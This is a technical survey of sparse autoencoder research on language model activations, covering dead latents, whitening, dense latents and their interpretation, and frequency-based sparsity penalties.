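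| Singular values | Variance in the top 4 directions | Effective rank from singular values | Effective rank from eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal to 1 | 4% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 equal to 50, 96 equal to 1 | 99% | 21 | 4.3 |

Simon and colleagues measure how concentrated the variance is using eigenvalues, after normalising each token. They advise that centering alone is not enough when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. Among the worst layers of their 19 models, all five with more than 20% of latents dead after centering were below this threshold, but so were three with less than 3% dead. A low effective rank therefore signals a risk of dead latents but does not reliably predict them. In the five language models, the worst layers had effective ranks of at least 20% of the dimension and no dead latents after centering.

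### Low-rank attention outputs

Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream and also on what each attention or feed-forward block adds to it. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared these sites using 10 million activation vectors for each. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. These figures come from singular values, so they are not comparable with the 2% guideline.

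The pattern appeared in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest 39% of directions in the attention output were enough to recover 99% of the increase in language-modelling loss caused by removing that output. The same recovery for the residual stream required 97% of its directions. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) also reports a low stable rank for the attention queries, keys and values of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

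However, the residual stream isn't always close to full rank. On code, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 2,000 for Qwen3 8B's residual stream and 2,410 for its attention output, both out of 4,096. They excluded activations with extreme norms, which can concentrate most of the variance in one direction. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 97% of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream when they included every token, but only 4% when they excluded the first token of each text.

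Part of the low rank comes from the output projection matrix $W^O$. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into a vector $Z$ and multiplies it by $W^O$ to get the attention output $O$. For a unit direction $e$ in the output, let $v = W^O e$. The variance along $e$ is then

$$\text{Var}(O e) = \text{Var}\!\left(Z \frac{v}{\|v\|}\right) \|v\|^2.$$

The variance of the attention output along a direction depends on how much the heads' outputs, $Z$, vary in the corresponding direction and how much $W^O$ stretches or shrinks that direction. Wang and colleagues found that variance in the strongest output directions mostly follows the variation in $Z$, while the steep decline among the weakest comes mainly from $W^O$. Their intuitive explanation is that the heads write to overlapping subspaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 heads with 128 dimensions each could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if none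 of their subspaces overlapped.

SAEs trained on attention outputs had many more dead latents. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64:

| Layer | Effective rank, attention output | Dead latents | Effective rank, residual stream | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

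The gap between the two sites persisted when Wang and colleagues halved or doubled the number of latents and the L0. Within a site, effective rank is a poor predictor of the share of dead latents. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but at an L0 of 32, 46% of the SAE's latents were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23.

Wang and colleagues regard the mechanism that causes latents to die as unresolved. It is probably not the one in Evo1, because attention outputs vary in far more than 16 directions. Latents should therefore be able to reach the top $k$ at initialisation. More of the deaths may happen during training. A mean offset could also contribute, because these SAEs encode the activation without subtracting a bias and start both biases at zero.

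### Starting latents in the active subspace

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting weights. They collect the strongest singular directions of the centred activations as the columns of a matrix $V$, using 768 of 4,096 by default, and project the random decoder directions onto them:

$$W_{dec} \leftarrow V V^\top W_{dec}, \qquad W_{enc} = W_{dec}^\top.$$

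The projection starts every latent in directions where the activations vary substantially. Without it, an average of 81% of a random decoder direction's squared length lies outside those 768 directions. Much of that part would add error whenever the latent fired, which may be one reason ordinary training suppresses so many latents.

On the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 latents and $k = 50$, this reduced the average number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4 and the normalised reconstruction error from 0.334 to 0.317. AuxK left 55 dead latents and an error of 0.322. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the choice of directions matters.

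With about a million latents, Active Subspace Initialization and SparseAdam together reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and these go stale while a latent is inactive. When the latent fires again, the update can be large enough to kill it again. SparseAdam updates the averages and weights only for latents with nonzero gradients. At this scale, Active Subspace Initialization without SparseAdam left more latents dead than AuxK did, but had lower reconstruction error.

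The method also left 5,308 latents dead at layer 7 and helped little on the residual stream. It failed when $k$ started large and gradually decreased during training. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure in JumpReLU SAEs that began with a high L0, whose latents drifted out of the active subspace early in training. In a blind rating of 100 latents, half from an ordinary SAE and half from one with the new initialisation, the two groups were about equally interpretable. So the method seems to increase the number of usable latents without improving their quality.

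Simon and colleagues found that initializing the latents in a subspace of the size Wang and colleagues recommend did not solve the problem of dead latents on Evo1, because one component still dominates any subspace of that size. Few latents died only when the subspace had one or two dimensions, which means that all 8,192 latents started on the same line or plane.

### PCA whitening

Whitening changes the data so that every direction has the same variance:

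1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ from each activation.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, its eigenvectors $e_j$ and its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$.
3. Replace the activation with the coordinates $z_j = e_j \cdot (x - \mu)/\sqrt{\lambda_j + \epsilon}$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids division by nearly zero.
4. Train the SAE to encode and reconstruct $z$.
5. To return to the original space, multiply each reconstructed coordinate by $\sqrt{\lambda_j + \epsilon}$, rotate back and add $\mu$.

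For example, if two components have standard deviations of 100 and 1, an activation with coordinates (150, 2) becomes (1.5, 2), and the second coordinate is now larger.

In Simon and colleagues' tests, whitening eliminated dead latents at initialisation in every model, including Evo1. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance without the rotation only reduced Evo1's share of dead latents from 73% to 49%, because the coordinates stayed correlated. Partial whitening, which replaces $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, reached zero at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. At that setting, two directions whose variances differed by a factor of 1,000 still differ by a factor of 16. White noise would also give zero dead latents at initialisation, so this result doesn't show that there are features to find.

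*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) provides better evidence about the learned latents. It compares ReLU and TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. Whitening raised sparse probing accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both designs and lowered explained variance by about 5%. It also improved the ReLU SAEs' scores on two tests of causal editing, but did not significantly change the TopK SAEs' scores. The probing result is more convincing because one of the editing tests was Spurious Correlation Removal, on which Chanin's perfect SAE did badly.

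They also ran a small planted test with two sparse sources mixed into two dimensions, trying about a million pairs of dictionary directions. The sparsest dictionaries largely coincided with the most accurate ones after whitening, but not without it. This supports whitening as a way to recover correlated sparse features, but the test had no dense component, so it doesn't show what happens when a dense subspace is present.

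### What whitening does to dense and sparse parts

Suppose a dense subspace of rank 24 is added to SynthSAEBench's 768 dimensions and holds 90% of the variance. After whitening, its share falls to 24/768, or 3.1%. The standard deviation of each dense coordinate falls from 17.1 to 1, while typical sparse coefficients stay near 4.5. The dense latents would therefore rarely displace sparse ones from the top 34.

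Whitening also reduces leakage. The dense subspace contains about 3.1% of a random planted direction's squared length before whitening and about 0.01% afterwards. A latent whose encoder matches the whitened feature therefore responds very little to the dense part. An experimenter has to map the learned decoder directions back to the original space before comparing them with the planted ones.

The cost depends on where the experimenter measures the reconstruction error. If $a_j$ and $\hat a_j$ are the original and reconstructed coordinates along $e_j$, the squared error in whitened space is approximately

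$$\sum_j \frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The SAE then gains little from reconstructing the dense subspace and may omit much of it, even though that subspace holds 90% of the original variance. If the experimenter converts the reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing the error, the $\lambda_j$ cancel and the dense part regains its full weight. Whitening then affects only the encoder's inputs, the choice of active latents and any sparsity penalty. Sarawatula and Klindt describe this second procedure but also say that their method gives all directions equal importance, which would be true of the error only if it were computed on the whitened activations.

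Delisle and Tan saw this trade-off in Qwen-2.5-7B. Whitening reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the error outside that direction fell by less than 2%, and in Gemma 2 2B it rose slightly.

Whitening uses only variances, so it shrinks a frequent sparse feature just as it would a dense direction with the same variance. The direction of SynthSAEBench's most frequent feature has a variance of about 7, so whitening reduces that feature's typical coefficient from 5 to about 1.9, while the coefficients of rare features stay near 4. Whitening also amplifies directions that contain only noise.

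### Low-rank data or a low-rank part

The same low effective rank can arise in three ways, and each means something different for feature recovery.

The activations as a whole may be low-rank, with almost no variance outside a few directions. Any sparse features must then share those directions, and having many features in so few directions can be enough to make them unrecoverable, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' planted-feature test. Many of the dead latents may be surplus, in which case reviving them would not help much.

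Alternatively, a strong low-rank component may be added to weaker sparse features that span many dimensions, as in the generator with $Ut$. The 100-dimensional example above fits this description. Its effective rank computed from eigenvalues is 4.3, but removing the four strong directions leaves 96 equal ones. Measuring effective rank again after removing the leading components helps separate this case from the first, though the remaining variance could still be noise even if it is spread evenly.

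A dense component with its variance concentrated in a few directions does not necessarily leave many latents dead. If one Gaussian direction holds 90% of the variance, its coordinate is still within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero on 8% of tokens, and on those tokens the other directions mostly determine which latents fire. With a rank of 24, the dense component varies in enough directions to give nearly every latent a chance to fire. A planted test with such a subspace would therefore mainly measure competition and leakage, not the widespread latent death seen in Evo1.

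Finally, the concentration may come from a few unusual tokens. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, but only 2.9% after they removed the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms.

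## Whether dense latents come from training or from the activations

SAEs trained on language models usually contain some latents that fire on 10–50% of tokens. If the activations include a varying dense term like $Ut$, an SAE should learn such latents. If every real feature is sparse, these dense latents are a fault that a better training method should remove.

### Early reasons to blame training

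In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe how a TopK SAE could reach a low error by learning the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and using them on nearly every token, without learning anything sparse. This strategy is close to principal component analysis and becomes competitive as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

They looked for such solutions in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, by averaging the firing rates of each SAE's 768 densest latents. Many dense latents appeared from about $k = 256$, especially at $k = 512$. At 512, adding latents to the dictionary hardly reduced the error, and removing a single latent no longer had a sparse effect on the model's logits. The latents were also noticeably harder to interpret, although one automated score rated an SAE of this kind as easy to explain. The score only measured how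 well a token pattern predicts when a latent fires, and that prediction is trivial for a latent that fires almost everywhere.

These solutions need a much higher L0 than researchers normally use. A $k$ of 256 is a third of GPT-2 Small's dimensions. The same fraction for Gemma 2 2B would be 768, but most public SAEs for that model have an L0 below 100.

Gao and colleagues also inspected the densest latents of various GPT-2 Small SAEs by hand and kept finding the same ones. The two densest tracked position in the 64-token passages. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more often towards the end, and the other on about 35%, more often towards the start. The next densest, a latent for the first token of the passage, fired on 30% of tokens. Another, for repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess notation, fired on 20%.

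The first-token latent is probably dense because of the SAE. Only one token in 64 is a first token, so about 95% of the latent's firings must have been on other tokens. Its large values, most often between 14.6 and 14.8, occurred only on first tokens. The rest were much smaller and looked uninterpretable, and the researchers suspected interference from other signals that overlap slightly with the first-token direction. If so, the model's signal is sparse, and the latent is dense only because the SAE doesn't cut off the small values this interference produces. By contrast, TopK was probably suppressing the lower values of the two position latents, so the underlying signal is present on more tokens than the latents fire on.

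The ten densest latents often included two with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense one always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs were an optimisation failure, with one latent cancelling the other's spurious activations.

### Opposite latents that never fire together

Two latents can cancel each other only if both are active on the same token. In these SAEs, a latent's pre-activation is $w \cdot (x - b_{dec})$, with no encoder bias. If two latents have exactly opposite encoder directions, their pre-activations are each other's negatives and cannot both be positive. The conjecture therefore requires latents whose decoder directions are opposite but whose encoder directions are not exactly opposite.

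Sun and colleagues measured both. Their antipodality score for latent $i$ is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\big(w^{enc}_i, w^{enc}_j\big)\,\cos\big(w^{dec}_i, w^{dec}_j\big).$$

Two exactly opposite latents score $(-1)(-1) = 1$. A score above 0.9 requires both cosines to exceed 0.9 in absolute value, since neither can exceed 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked the signs and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

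In Gemma 2 2B, most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The score rose with firing rate in every SAE examined, including TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and a JumpReLU SAE on an earlier Gemma layer. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), a workshop paper from the same line of work, also reported nearly antipodal pairs.

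According to a companion workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This is strong evidence against the two cancelling each other in those SAEs, and it is what we would expect if they represent opposite signs of one direction. Having opposite signs may also explain why one latent in each pair looked uninterpretable to Gao and colleagues. If one latent fires on repetitive text, its opposite fires on text that is less repetitive than usual. Those examples look like ordinary prose, so a reader would struggle to notice what they have in common.

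So the signal may be real even though the SAE splits it into two latents, which it does because latents cannot take negative values. A count of dense latents can therefore be twice the number of dense signals.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

The most direct test of the artifact hypothesis removes the suspected cause from the activations and trains again. Sun and colleagues ran it at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer:

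1. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text.
2. They measured how often each latent fired over 100 million tokens from another corpus, and selected those active on more than 10%.
3. They set the component of every activation within the span of these latents to zero. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the span, this replaces $x$ with $x - QQ^\top x$.
4. They trained a new SAE on the altered activations and measured its firing rates.
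5. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the span of an equal number of non-dense latents.

The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. This held with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In every SAE, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training would not remove them.

The dense latents depended on one particular subspace, which rules out some kinds of artifact. If they arose whatever the data, for example because a TopK SAE has to fill $k$ places on every token, they should have reappeared. If the SAE were approximating principal component analysis, it should have learned dense latents for the next strongest directions.

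The control is only partly comparable because it probably removed more directions but much less variance. If most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, 100 of them span about 50 directions, while 100 unrelated sparse latents span close to 100. A stricter control would remove equal variance from the rest of the activations, which would help separate the effect of density from the effect of how much variance is removed.

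The last layer is also an unusual place to test, because the share of dense latents is stable across layers 5–23 but rises in the last two layers, where many dense latents relate to the model's output. There is still some reason to expect a similar result at other layers, since Deng and colleagues removed up to 84% of dense latents at layer 12 by giving the dense part a separate 24-dimensional path.

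A more serious problem is that a dense subspace may not contain a dense variable. Suppose 200 sparse features are each on in 1% of tokens, independently, and each has a direction with a small positive component along the same unit vector $u$. At least one feature is on in $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$ of tokens, so the activation usually has a nonzero component along $u$. An SAE too narrow to give each feature its own latent could lower its error by learning one dense latent along $u$. Removing $u$ from the data would prevent that latent from forming, just as it would if the model stored a single dense variable there.

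In the generator's notation, these activations have no $Ut$ term. The retraining test therefore shows that density comes from the activations, but it does not distinguish a dense variable from many sparse features whose directions share a common component. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features. Training can also add density, as it did in Plascencia's planted test.

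Widening the dictionary is one way to tell the two cases apart. A dense latent that represents a sum of sparse features should break up once each feature can have its own latent, whereas one that represents a real dense variable should remain. Doubling the width, as in the retraining test, is a weak version of this check if the model has millions of features.

### The same subspace from different seeds

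*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that the dense latents of SAEs trained from different random seeds span much the same subspace, but that the individual latents within it change. The shared subspace is evidence for a real signal, because noise should fall in different parts of activation space for each seed. The changing latents are evidence that a single dense latent is often not a natural unit of the model.

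An SAE's freedom to rotate its pairs within a dense subspace would explain this. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper on comparing representations, makes the more general point that an SAE's exact symmetries only reorder its latents or rescale them by positive factors, but an approximate freedom to choose the axes can remain within a group of latents that are active together. This applies especially to dense latents, which are active together more than any others.

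The best-measured example of this pattern involves mostly rare latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. They called a latent unstable if at most 5% of the other runs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 10% of latents were unstable. The leading directions of one run's unstable latents accurately described the unstable latents in other runs, so here too the same subspace recurred across runs even though the individual latents did not.

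The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. About 1,600 latents firing at the lower rate account for roughly 3 of the 64 active on each token, so fewer than 30 of the unstable latents can be dense. The experiment supports the idea that an SAE's axes within a shared subspace are arbitrary, but it does not replicate the finding about dense latents.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Agreement between seeds is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a plausible description. There seems to be no comparable control for the dense subspace.

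Gao and colleagues found the same position latents in every SAE, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the seed result. They identified these latents by the tokens that activated them, and two latents can fire on similar tokens without pointing in the same direction. Position may also be a special case in GPT-2, because it varies about as strongly as any other signal in most layers, and a direction with much more variance than its neighbours can't rotate freely among them.

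SAEs trained at different layers also learn similar dense subspaces. Sun and colleagues compared the spans of latents active on more than 20% of tokens using principal angles, which are near 0° when two subspaces overlap and near 90° when they share little. The dense subspace was similar within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, then changed sharply in the last few layers. Spans of 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents had median angles near 90°. Each layer has its own SAE, so random faults in training would not produce this similarity. But strong directions of any kind tend to persist in the residual stream, so the result doesn't show what the subspace represents.

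Some dense latents have decoder directions unusually similar to the decoder bias or its opposite, but this similarity alone does not show whether the latents come from the activations or from training. If a dense signal in the activations is not centred on zero, the bias has to contain its typical value, which would produce the alignment. Latents that help to reconstruct a constant offset before the bias has learned it would also align with the bias, and their density would result from slow training.

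### Six classes of dense latent

If dense latents represent signals that the model uses, at least some should have a recognisable function. Sun and colleagues looked for functions in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer, and sorted dense latents into six classes:

| Class | Measure | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
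| Context-binding | Share of steering-induced changes of topic that go the intended way | Above 75% |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction's length in the ten directions that the output reads most weakly | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that begin with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well the token's part of speech predicts firing (AUC) | Above 0.75 |
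| Principal component | Cosine with the first principal component | Above 0.75 |

For the position class, the researchers projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each decoder direction and correlated the results with distance from the last period, the last newline and the start of the text. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, and those that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to newlines inserted purely as formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks.

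A cutoff of 0.4 admits latents that represent much more than position. If a latent's direction blended five independent Gaussian signals of equal strength, its rank correlation with each would be about 0.43, and it would pass the test for any of them. Sun and colleagues found that latents that correlate with distance from a period also tend to correlate with distance from a newline, and they suspect that some of these latents mix the two signals.

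The meaningful-word latents occur mainly in layers 0–4. Single parts of speech predicted their firing poorly, so the researchers tried broader groups and settled on one that combines nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This group predicted firing with an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents. Because group membership and firing are both yes-or-no variables, the AUC is the average of how often the token is in the group when the latent fires and how often it is outside the group when the latent does not fire. Roughly one token in five therefore does not fit the description.

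Many of these early latents fire just often enough to count as dense. The number that count as dense jumps from layer to layer at a threshold of 5% or 10%, but not at 20% or 30%, and Sun and colleagues attribute the jumps to variability in SAE training. Part of speech also fits $Ut$ poorly, because a signal present on every noun, verb, adjective and adverb and absent elsewhere is a very frequent on-off feature.

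Alphabet latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with the same character. At layer 25, 114 latents did this, but only 21 of them were dense. These 21 made up 20% of the dense latents, so about 105 of the 16,384 latents were dense in total. One latent for the letter R fired on 16% of tokens, although far fewer English words begin with R. It probably represents small changes in the odds of an R, which matter even when another letter is more likely. Narrower latents, such as one for tokens beginning with "br", fired on only 0.6% of tokens. The dense and sparse latents seem to differ mainly in how finely they divide the same kind of information, so some of the density here may depend on how the SAE divides its dictionary.

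The principal component class is the closest to what Gao and colleagues feared, but it is small. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component. Other dense latents had only small projections onto the top five components, and changing the L0 or the number of latents neither removed the pair nor added many similar ones. Sun and colleagues could not interpret these latents. Massive activations on a few tokens can dominate the first principal component, so the pair, like GPT-2's first-token latent, might be dense because a sparse signal leaks small values onto many other tokens.

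### Steering the context-binding latents

The measures described so far rely on correlations or on reading the SAE's weights. For two classes, Sun and colleagues also changed the activations and observed the effect on the output.

Context-binding latents appear mostly in middle layers and fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. The topics they fire on vary from text to text. In one text, latent 7541 at layer 12 fired on facts about casinos and its opposite, 2009, fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. The active latent in a pair often switched when the main topic changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register that marks which of the text's current topics is active.

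To test this, they gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of text and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair had fired. The model then continued the text once without steering and once steered towards each latent. To steer, they removed the activation's component along the pair's directions and added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the text. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or marked it as unclear.

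A continuation might have favoured one topic without steering, so they counted only cases in which steering changed the judgement. For several pairs in the middle layers, more than 75% of these flips went in the intended direction, and one pair at layer 13 reached 81.5%. If steering had no directional effect, about half would go that way. With 40 flips, the minimum for including a pair, a result above 75% would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. General damage from steering is not a good explanation either, because it would affect both directions equally.

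Among the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when the example phrases came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the latents take their meaning from the context.

This doesn't establish that the direction's meaning changes between texts, because it could have one fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise across them. For instance, it might separate background description from recent events, and the two topics in each text might happen to fall on different sides. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They also note that descriptions of any SAE latent may overfit the text its examples come from. Running the same comparison on ordinary sparse latents would show how much of the change is specific to these pairs.

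Under either interpretation, moving along the direction changes what the model writes, so the direction is not just noise that the SAE fitted. A generator should put a topic that has its own direction in the sparse sum, because the topic is absent from most tokens. A direction that the model reuses for whatever topic is current varies on nearly every token, so one coordinate of $t$ represents it better.

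### Ablating directions that the output barely reads

The nullspace latents lie partly in the directions that have the least effect on the output of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. At layer 25, 99.6% of all latents had less than 0.2 of their encoder direction's length in the ten weakest directions. Three quarters of the other latents were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

These latents align with the nullspace less closely than the class name suggests. A length ratio of 0.2 is about three times what a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would have, but 96% of the squared length still lies outside the nullspace. The concentration of dense latents above the cutoff makes a chance result unlikely.

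Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents capture the confidence signal that entropy neurons write. For latents with a ratio above 0.3, they replaced the activation's component along the decoder direction with that of the decoder bias. They then measured the change in the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They used one latent from each pair and compared these latents with 50 random ones.

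Some of the nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing the direction shared by 14325 and its opposite, 13748, lowered the entropy. Freezing the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation made the effect much smaller.

Removing a component that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero should lower the entropy, because it shortens the activation and the normalisation then scales up all the logits. Freezing the normalisation factor prevents this.

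The same argument limits what the frozen-normalisation test can show. Any large component in these directions would affect entropy in this way, even if it did nothing to make the model's confidence more accurate. The test identifies the path from the direction to the output but doesn't show that the model varies the component to regulate its confidence.

Other evidence supports regulation. The combined activation of latents 13748 and 14325 correlated strongly with entropy from token to token. Part of that correlation is automatic for the same reason, but late layers in other models contain entropy neurons that adjust confidence in this way. This pair has the clearest causal explanation of all the dense latents.

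Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents may track attention sinks, which Cancedda linked to the same weakly read directions in Llama 2. No attention layer follows layer 25, so such a signal there could only be left over from earlier layers.

Both interventions act on a direction in the residual stream. The steering removes both members of a pair and then adds one direction back, and the ablation overwrites everything along a decoder direction, whether or not the latent is active. They are therefore good evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that it is the model's own axis, because a neighbouring direction in the same dense subspace might have a similar or larger effect.

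### The dense latents without an explanation

Across the whole model, the six classes account for less than half of the dense latents. The rest could be unrecognised real signals, rotated mixtures of known signals, sums of sparse features or leakage. No published work seems to have repeated the retraining test on another model. Nearly all of the classification comes from one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, with a single width and sparsity setting for each layer.

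The best available check on the idea that dense latents are sums of sparse features uses a much wider dictionary. In the informal note *Interpretable dense features* (2025), Chen and Batson of Anthropic inspected the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a model's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

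Chen and Batson had often assumed that dense features were noise, but they found plausible interpretations for six of the ten. Most of the six concerned low-level tokenisation and grammar, such as content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence might end. With 30 million features available, Chen and Batson had expected the dictionary to split dense features into rarer ones, and they were surprised that any survived. Because these ten did, they suspect that all of them have some interpretable role.

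That is useful evidence against the narrow-dictionary explanation, since the dictionary was wide enough to split a sum of sparse features into separate ones. But it comes from ten features in a different kind of dictionary, and training does not always use extra width to separate what an experimenter wants separated. Only the densest feature, for content words, had a clear counterpart among the dense latents that the Sun-led workshop paper described. Chen and Batson suggest that each of the four features they could not interpret may be part of a subspace that would make more sense as a whole.

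The transcoder's dense features did not form antipodal pairs. The two with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson consider this consistent with the SAE results, because a model's computations on positive and negative values of a signal need not have opposite effects. Antipodal pairs therefore may not appear in every kind of dictionary.

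A dense latent may be one axis of a real subspace, so it is also risky to treat a high firing rate as a defect. A reader's comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025) raised this objection before most of the evidence was available. The commenter argued that if frequent latents are basis directions for a dense subspace, splitting them into rarer latents could move the SAE further from the model's own features even as its interpretability scores improve.

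## Penalising latents that fire often

If dense latents are a fault, a change to the training loss might prevent them. This is fairly easy to try with JumpReLU SAEs because the experimenter can rewrite their sparsity penalty, whereas a TopK SAE controls sparsity only through the number $k$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested the idea when they introduced JumpReLU SAEs in 2024. On Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. A Gated SAE is an earlier design that can compute the same function as a JumpReLU SAE but trains with an L1 penalty.

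The frequent latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, or fewer than 80 latents, but they can still be a sizeable share of the latents active on a given token. For example, 70 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens would account for an average of 14 active latents per token, and the SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100.

### Why an L0 penalty allows frequent latents

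Let $\omega_i$ be the share of tokens in a training batch on which latent $i$ fires. Averaged over the batch, the L0 penalty for an SAE with $L$ latents is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{L} \omega_i = \lambda L \bar\omega,$$

where $\bar\omega$ is the mean firing rate. The penalty depends on the mean and nothing else. One latent that fires on 30% of tokens costs the same as thirty that each fire on 1%, so training will produce the frequent latent whenever it reduces the reconstruction error more. The same holds for TopK, where $k$ fixes the sum of the firing rates but not how the latents divide it.

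Firing rates can become very uneven. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recorded the firing rate of the most frequent latent in each of many SAEs. The median was at least 99% for ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and about 60% for TopK. Latents active on more than 90% of inputs typically made up only 0.02–0.04% of the dictionary, but in one JumpReLU SAE on Pythia they made up 10%. So although Gated SAEs may have fewer dense latents than JumpReLU SAEs, they usually have at least one that is almost always on.

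### Adding a cost that grows with frequency

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the L0 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{L} \omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the firing rate, and the two are equal when the firing rate is $\omega_0$. For a latent that fires much less often than $\omega_0$, the second term adds little to the penalty.

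Two latents are enough to show the difference. Suppose they fire on 30% and 1% of tokens, and compare them with two latents that each fire on 15.5%:

| Firing rates | L0 penalty | Quadratic, $\omega_0 = 0.1$ | Quadratic, $\omega_0 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 1% | $0.31\lambda$ | $1.21\lambda$ | $9.32\lambda$ |
| 15.5% and 15.5% | $0.31\lambda$ | $0.79\lambda$ | $5.12\lambda$ |

The L0 penalty is the same in both rows. The quadratic penalty is lower when the two latents fire equally often, and in the unequal case nearly all of it comes from the frequent latent.

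During training, the penalty acts through each latent's threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had shown that under the L0 penalty, a threshold settles where one more firing reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average. Differentiating the quadratic penalty changes that amount to

$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{2\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right).$$

With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, each additional firing has to reduce the error by $1.2\lambda$ for a latent active on 1% of tokens, and by $7\lambda$ for one active on 30%. The frequent latent's threshold therefore rises until its weaker firings disappear.

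A simpler option would be to penalise only the squared firing rates, $\lambda\sum_i \omega_i^2$. Smith and colleagues rejected this because it barely penalises very rare latents. For a given mean firing rate, the penalty is smallest when all the rates are equal, so it would remove rare latents as well as frequent ones.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents from scratch on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data. They tried $\omega_0$ at 0.1 and 0.01 and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs over a range of L0 values.

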